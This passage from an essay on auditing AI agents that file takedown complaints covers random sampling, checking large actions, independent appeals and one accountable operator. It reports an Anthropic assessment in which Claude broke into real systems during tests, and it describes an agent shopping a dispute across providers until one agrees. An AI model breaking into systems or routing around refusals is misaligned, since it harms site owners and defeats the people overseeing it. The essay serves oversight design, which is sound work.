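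The best way to detect the agent's mistakes is to audit a random sample of its actions instead of counting complaints. YouTube's dispute figures can't show how many of its claims are wrong, because nobody knows how many uploaders leave wrong claims undisputed. An auditor who checked 1,000 random claims and found 20 wrong ones could estimate that the true rate was probably between 1% and 3%. At five minutes per claim, the audit would take about 83 hours, though checking ownership would often take longer.

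Random samples are bad at finding rare disasters. If ten actions in a billion took down whole websites, a sample of 1,000 would have about a one in 100,000 chance of including any of them. An auditor should therefore also check every action above a certain size. Looking only where problems seem likely is also risky. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 test transcripts, which found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems but missed a group of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no others as serious. It also agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate the incidents, which is sensible because a model may overlook its own mistakes.

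When the target of a complaint contests it, an independent person should decide. Content ID lets the claimant decide, and EU law only partly fixes this. An AI agent makes the problem harder because it can take the same dispute to a website, a host and a registrar, each with its own appeal process or none. The operator should have to pause the whole campaign while one person decides the case, and tell every later recipient about earlier refusals. Otherwise the agent can keep looking for the one company in 20 that agrees. Emergencies such as phishing would need an exception, because a few days' delay could let someone empty a bank account.

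Finally, one named party should be responsible for the whole outcome. A name on the form isn't enough. Ukie's name was on Graceware's notices, but the person running the service trusted Graceware to be right. The responsible party needs the power to stop the agent and withdraw its complaints, much as the safety lead in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment had the authority to change anyone's work. An AI agent could carry out some of these duties, but it can't pay damages. The operator is the natural choice because only it can see every complaint its agents have sent.
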